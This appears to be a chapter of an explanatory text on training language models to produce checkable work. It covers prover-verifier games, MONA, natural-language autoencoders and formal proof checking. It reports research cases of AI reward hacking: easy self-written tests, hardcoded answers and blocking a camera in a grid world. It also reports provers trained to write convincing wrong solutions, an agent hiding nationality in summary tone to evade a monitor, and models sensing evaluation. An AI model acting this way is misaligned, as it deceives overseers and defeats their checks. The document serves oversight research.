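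Before using any of these models in an objective function, engineers would therefore have to test its predictions on new supervisors doing the actual job. They would also have to test the optimised plans with those supervisors, because an optimiser can exploit gaps in a workload model as it can in any other score.

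## Training language models to produce work that people can check

Language models can write controllers, and they are themselves products of optimisation. Once a model has learned to continue text, engineers usually train it further by reinforcement learning. The model writes many answers to a problem, a person or a program scores them, and the training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. If the score depends only on the final answer, the training does not reward working that a person can follow. Anyone deciding whether to rely on the answer is then in much the same position as Bainbridge's supervisor, checking a machine that may be better at the task than they are.

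### Right answers that people struggled to check

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, measured this effect at OpenAI, using a model from the GPT-4 family and grade-school maths problems. They call a solution legible if it is clear and easy to check. (Dragan and colleagues used the same word for a movement that reveals its goal early.)

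The researchers first rewarded the model only for correct answers. It became very good at the problems, but its solutions grew longer because it solved each problem in several ways. Late in training, its solutions were largely unintelligible, even when the answer was right.

The researchers then had 75 paid contractors judge whether solutions were correct, with 45 seconds for each. Every contractor saw a balanced mix of right and wrong solutions from each stage of training, worked for at most four hours, and got no feedback on their judgements. The researchers dropped four who did no better than chance. They collected 15,983 judgements, more than 200 per person. People could reliably judge solutions from before the training, but were noticeably slower and less accurate with solutions from after it. Their accuracy fell most on problems that the model itself often got wrong, where checking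 matters most.

Some of the decline may be due to the solutions' length, since 45 seconds is not long to read one that works through the problem several times. Length would still matter to a busy supervisor, but a reader with ten minutes might have done much better. The test also differed from most supervision in its mix of right and wrong solutions, because errors are usually rare and people may stop looking for them.

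### A weaker model as a stand-in for the reader

Having people check every solution during training would be slow and expensive, so Kirchner and colleagues used a much weaker language model as a substitute. They call the model that writes solutions the prover and the weaker one the verifier. In the main experiment, the verifier's initial training had used about a thousandth as much computing as the prover's. The two models then trained in rounds:

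1. The verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using examples from the original prover and from earlier rounds.
2. The prover practises two roles, which its instructions specify. In the helpful role, it earns a reward for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly. In the sneaky role, it earns a reward for incorrect solutions that the verifier scores highly.
3. The researchers add the new solutions to the verifier's examples, return both models to their original state and start the next round.

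The sneaky role gives the verifier practice with errors that are hard to spot. Without it, the prover might learn to write solutions that merely look tidy. The researchers want the verifier to have two properties from the theory of proofs, though neural networks can only approximate them. Completeness means that the verifier accepts the helpful prover's correct solutions, and soundness means that it rejects every incorrect solution that a similar prover could write.

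In the most successful version, the reward for a solution was

$$R = \begin{cases} s & \text{if } s > 0 \text{ and the answer suits the role} \\ -s & \text{if } s > 0 \text{ and it does not} \\ -1 & \text{if } s \le 0 \end{cases}$$

where $s$ is the verifier's score minus the average score of the prover's solutions to the same problem. Suppose the helpful prover writes two correct solutions with $s$ at 0.8 and −0.3, and two incorrect ones at 0.5 and −1.0. The correct solutions earn 0.8 and −1, and the incorrect ones −0.5 and −1. The less convincing correct solution thus earns less than the more convincing wrong one.

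Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that always put correctness first, but it worked less well. The helpful and sneaky solutions quickly developed different styles, and the researchers suspect that the verifier learned to recognise the style instead of checking the maths.

With the better reward, the contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately as the rounds went on. By the end, the solutions were as easy to check as those from before the training, and many more of them were correct. However, the prover solved fewer problems than the one trained only for correct answers, a loss the researchers call a legibility tax.

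Some of the sneaky solutions also became subtler. In an early round, the prover answered a question about lemonade sales by speculating about the seller's relatives. Two rounds later, it worked out the cost of painting three rooms in sensible steps, but divided 1,150 by 400 and got 3.25 instead of 2.875. The error raised the amount of paint to buy from three gallons to four, and each person's share from $75 to $100. In the same round, the prover also made a more obvious mistake when it counted only 11 days in November.

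According to the abstract, people also became worse at judging the sneaky solutions. This result comes from a pilot study with ten people, who saw the rounds in order over about a month, so they may just have become tired. The possible decline is still worrying because the same model writes both the honest and the sneaky solutions, so the training that makes its honest solutions easier to check also gives it practice at writing convincing wrong ones.

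The method depends on how weak the verifier is. Training became unstable when the verifier was ten times smaller than the prover. For example, one prover's solution to a problem about the age of a girl's father discussed "useful concepts" at length and gave the answer as 385 dollars. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it did not become harder to fool over the training rounds, and the prover's solutions were accurate but hard to read. Engineers would therefore have to find a suitable verifier size for each task, and run tests with people to see whether the verifier is a good substitute for human checkers.

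Kirchner and colleagues suggested that the legibility tax might be avoidable if one model solved the problem and another rewrote the solution for readers. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tests this idea by leaving the solver unchanged and training a translator to rewrite its solutions in a form that a verifier can check. In the experiments, solutions became easier to check without losing accuracy. The evidence for this improvement is only qualitative, and the paper leaves tests with people to future work, so it doesn't show how much the translations would help a human reader.

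A translated solution also need not describe how the solver found the answer. Kirchner and colleagues distinguish a legible solution from an explanation, which describes the model's reasoning, right or wrong. A legible solution lets the reader check the answer without knowing how the model reached it.

### Rewarding a step before its results are known

A reader can check a maths solution as a whole, but language models also work as agents that take many actions in a row, and an early action can distort the evaluation of later ones. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a training method for such agents. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for the rewards that come after it. An agent can therefore learn a plan in which each step looks harmless but the steps together earn a high score in a way that its designers would not want. MONA, short for "myopic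 optimization with non-myopic approval", credits an action only with

$$r^I + r^A$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer can be a person or a program, and has to make the estimate without seeing what actually follows.

In one of the test environments, a language model receives a programming task in plain English. It first writes ten test cases, each with an input and the correct output, and then writes a program that should pass them. Another language model scores the tests for correctness but ignores how much of the task they cover. The program's score depends on how many of the tests it passes.

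This leaves a loophole. If the task is to write a program that recognises prime numbers, the agent can choose ten inputs that are all prime. Every test is correct, and a program that always answers "yes" passes them all. With invented scores, the choice looks like this:

| Tests | Score for tests | Score for program | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primes and other numbers | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Only primes | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.9 |

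Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the choice of tests with the total reward, so it favours easy tests. MONA credits the choice with 0.9 whether the tests are easy or thorough. This removes the advantage of writing easy tests, but it doesn't teach the agent to write thorough ones.

Farquhar and colleagues trained the agent ten times with each method. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write easy tests and earned high scores, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, it earned lower scores during training but wrote better programs. Both methods used the same scores and differed only in which actions got credit for them. The environment was artificial in one respect, because the researchers had instructed the model to behave like a bad programmer to leave room for improvement.

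MONA discourages plans that the overseer can't follow. The first step of such a plan earns nothing extra, because later reward doesn't count and an overseer who sees no use for the step has no reason to approve it. The overseer doesn't have to recognise that the plan is harmful. Like explicable planning, MONA favours actions that make sense to an observer, but it does so during training. The overseer can therefore take hours over a judgement, or even commission research, whereas a drone's supervisor might have seconds. However, a plan that satisfies a team of experts in training could still puzzle the person who supervises the agent later.

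### When approval depends on results

A second environment shows why the overseer's estimate has to be a genuine prediction. An agent summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. The researchers set up the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while finances did so only 70% of the time. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent encoded nationality in the tone of its summaries. For a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113, the summary described the finances favourably. For an English teacher with the same figures, it warned that there was hardly any money to spare. A language model that monitored the summaries for mentions of nationality found almost nothing to penalise.

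With MONA, changing the nationality didn't affect the agent's decisions, and the agent did about as well as anyone could without that information. In this first version, the approval came from a language model that judged the summary. Farquhar and colleagues then had a fixed copy of the agent make the loan decision and used the result as the approval. Approval based on results brings back the incentive that MONA is meant to remove, so the agent again learned to hide the nationality in its summaries, which led the copy to better-scoring decisions.

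No people acted as overseers in these experiments. Language models supplied the judgements in the programming and loan environments, and the researchers calculated them in the third, a simple grid world. The agents followed the incentives as expected, but the experiments did not test how well human overseers would predict the usefulness of a step, or how tiring they would find it.

MONA also can't prevent an agent from cheating in a single step. In the programming task, the agent could write a program that recognises the ten test inputs and prints the stored answers. The agent could also win approval by persuading the overseer that a bad step is a good one. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise making each step small enough for the overseer to judge accurately.

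### What short-sighted training gives up

An agent that learns only steps an overseer approves of will miss good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37, which Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol. Top players at first thought the move was a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant. An overseer asked to predict its usefulness would probably have rejected it. Rejecting it would have had no benefit, because the rules of Go define winning exactly and a strange move that wins is a good one. In most supervised work, the score only approximates what people want, so an incomprehensible plan with a high score may be either brilliant or a way round the rules.

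As a compromise, engineers can give an action credit for the next few rewards and rely on the overseer's estimate for everything after that. In the grid world, an agent has to push one block into a hole, and a camera ends the task when it sees the block go in. If the agent first blocks the camera's view with one of two blocks, it can push both into the hole and score twice. When the overseer's approval was accurate, the agent did the job properly even with credit for only the immediate reward. When approval was less accurate, it needed credit for more of the later rewards to succeed, but with credit for too many it learned to block the camera.

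In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, which they thought could do only limited harm. They preferred to monitor those systems, and intended MONA for future ones whose plans people could no longer evaluate.

### Translating a model's internal activity into text

Legibility training and MONA both rely on what a model writes or does, but part of its processing may never appear in its text. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) explained why this problem had become more urgent for Anthropic. Anthropic had found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

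Anthropic's team had mainly aimed to explain completely how neural networks work by breaking them into understandable parts. That has proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on research likely to improve safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

One method that Lindsey considers promising is to translate internal activity into text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, do this with two copies of the model under study:

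1. The researchers record an activation, a long list of numbers that represents the model's internal state at one point in a text.
2. The first copy turns the numbers into a description in words.
3. The second copy receives only the description and tries to reproduce the numbers.
4. Reinforcement learning rewards both copies when the reproduced numbers are close to the originals.

A description that leaves out important information makes the numbers harder to reproduce, so the descriptions tend to become more informative. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model's internal state indicated that it was being tested, although its answers did not mention this. Automated auditors with the method were also better than those without it at investigating a model that researchers had trained to misbehave.

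The reward measures only how well the second copy reproduces the numbers, not whether the description is true. A description could contain a false statement that happens to help, or carry information in its wording, as the loan summaries did. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the training does not directly encourage faithful or understandable descriptions, and they used other methods to confirm their audit's findings.

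Simpler tools give single words instead of descriptions. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved one such tool, which lists the concepts a model represents partway through its calculations. The original averaged measurements from many places in a text, some of them very noisy. The new version groups similar activations and largely ignores groups that give poor results. It found the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably, though Ayonrinde and Lindsey present this as an early result.

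Anthropic already uses monitors based on text translation in its live systems. But according to Lindsey, the tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence against misbehaviour. Supervisors would therefore do better to treat a translation as a reason to investigate than as proof of what the model was doing.

### Certification without understanding

For some tasks, people can know that the work is correct without following it. A proof assistant such as Lean is a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier results by fixed rules. Readers have to trust the program and make sure the theorem means what they think it means, but they don't have to read the proof. In 2016, three computer scientists used a supercomputer to settle a question about colouring whole numbers. The proof took up 200 terabytes, far more than anyone could read,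 but a program checked it.

Proof assistants are much closer to being sound than Kirchner and colleagues' verifier, which resisted only a limited set of attacks. Unless the checking program has a bug, it will reject a false step however it is written. Engineers can therefore reward a model for proofs that pass the check, without a legibility tax, and have another model explain them later. Engineers can also prove properties of software, and Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* reports that language models are making this feasible on a much larger scale.

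As with the Pong proof, someone still has to check that the statement covers what matters. If a model also writes the statement, it can choose one that is easy to prove, as the programming agent did with its tests. Siu and colleagues' participants often missed such gaps in coverage.

A supervisor's job includes some decisions that a program can check and others that it can't.

| Decision | What a program can check | What a person still has to judge |
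|---|---|---|
| Turning an aircraft | Whether it will stay 5 miles from the others if all fly as predicted | Whether the prediction is realistic |
| Accepting a drone schedule | Whether it meets the stated time and fuel limits | Whether the priorities still fit the mission |
| Approving a controller | Whether it has a stated property in a model of the world | Whether the property and the model are the right ones |
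| Attacking a target | Whether the target is on an approved list | Whether it is really hostile |
| Correcting a swarm | Whether it is behind its expected progress | Whether to wait or intervene |

Legibility training would be most useful for the judgements in the last column, but Kirchner and colleagues' method needs problems with known answers. They hope that a model trained on such problems would also write clearly about other problems, but they did not test this. MONA does not need known answers, but it still needs an overseer whose predictions are good enough to guide the agent.

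A certificate also does little to help a supervisor predict or interrupt a machine. A proof might guarantee that a drone never leaves its assigned area, but if the drone suddenly turns towards the boundary, a supervisor who doesn't know why may still stop it. If the proof assumed light winds and a storm is approaching, stopping the drone may be right.
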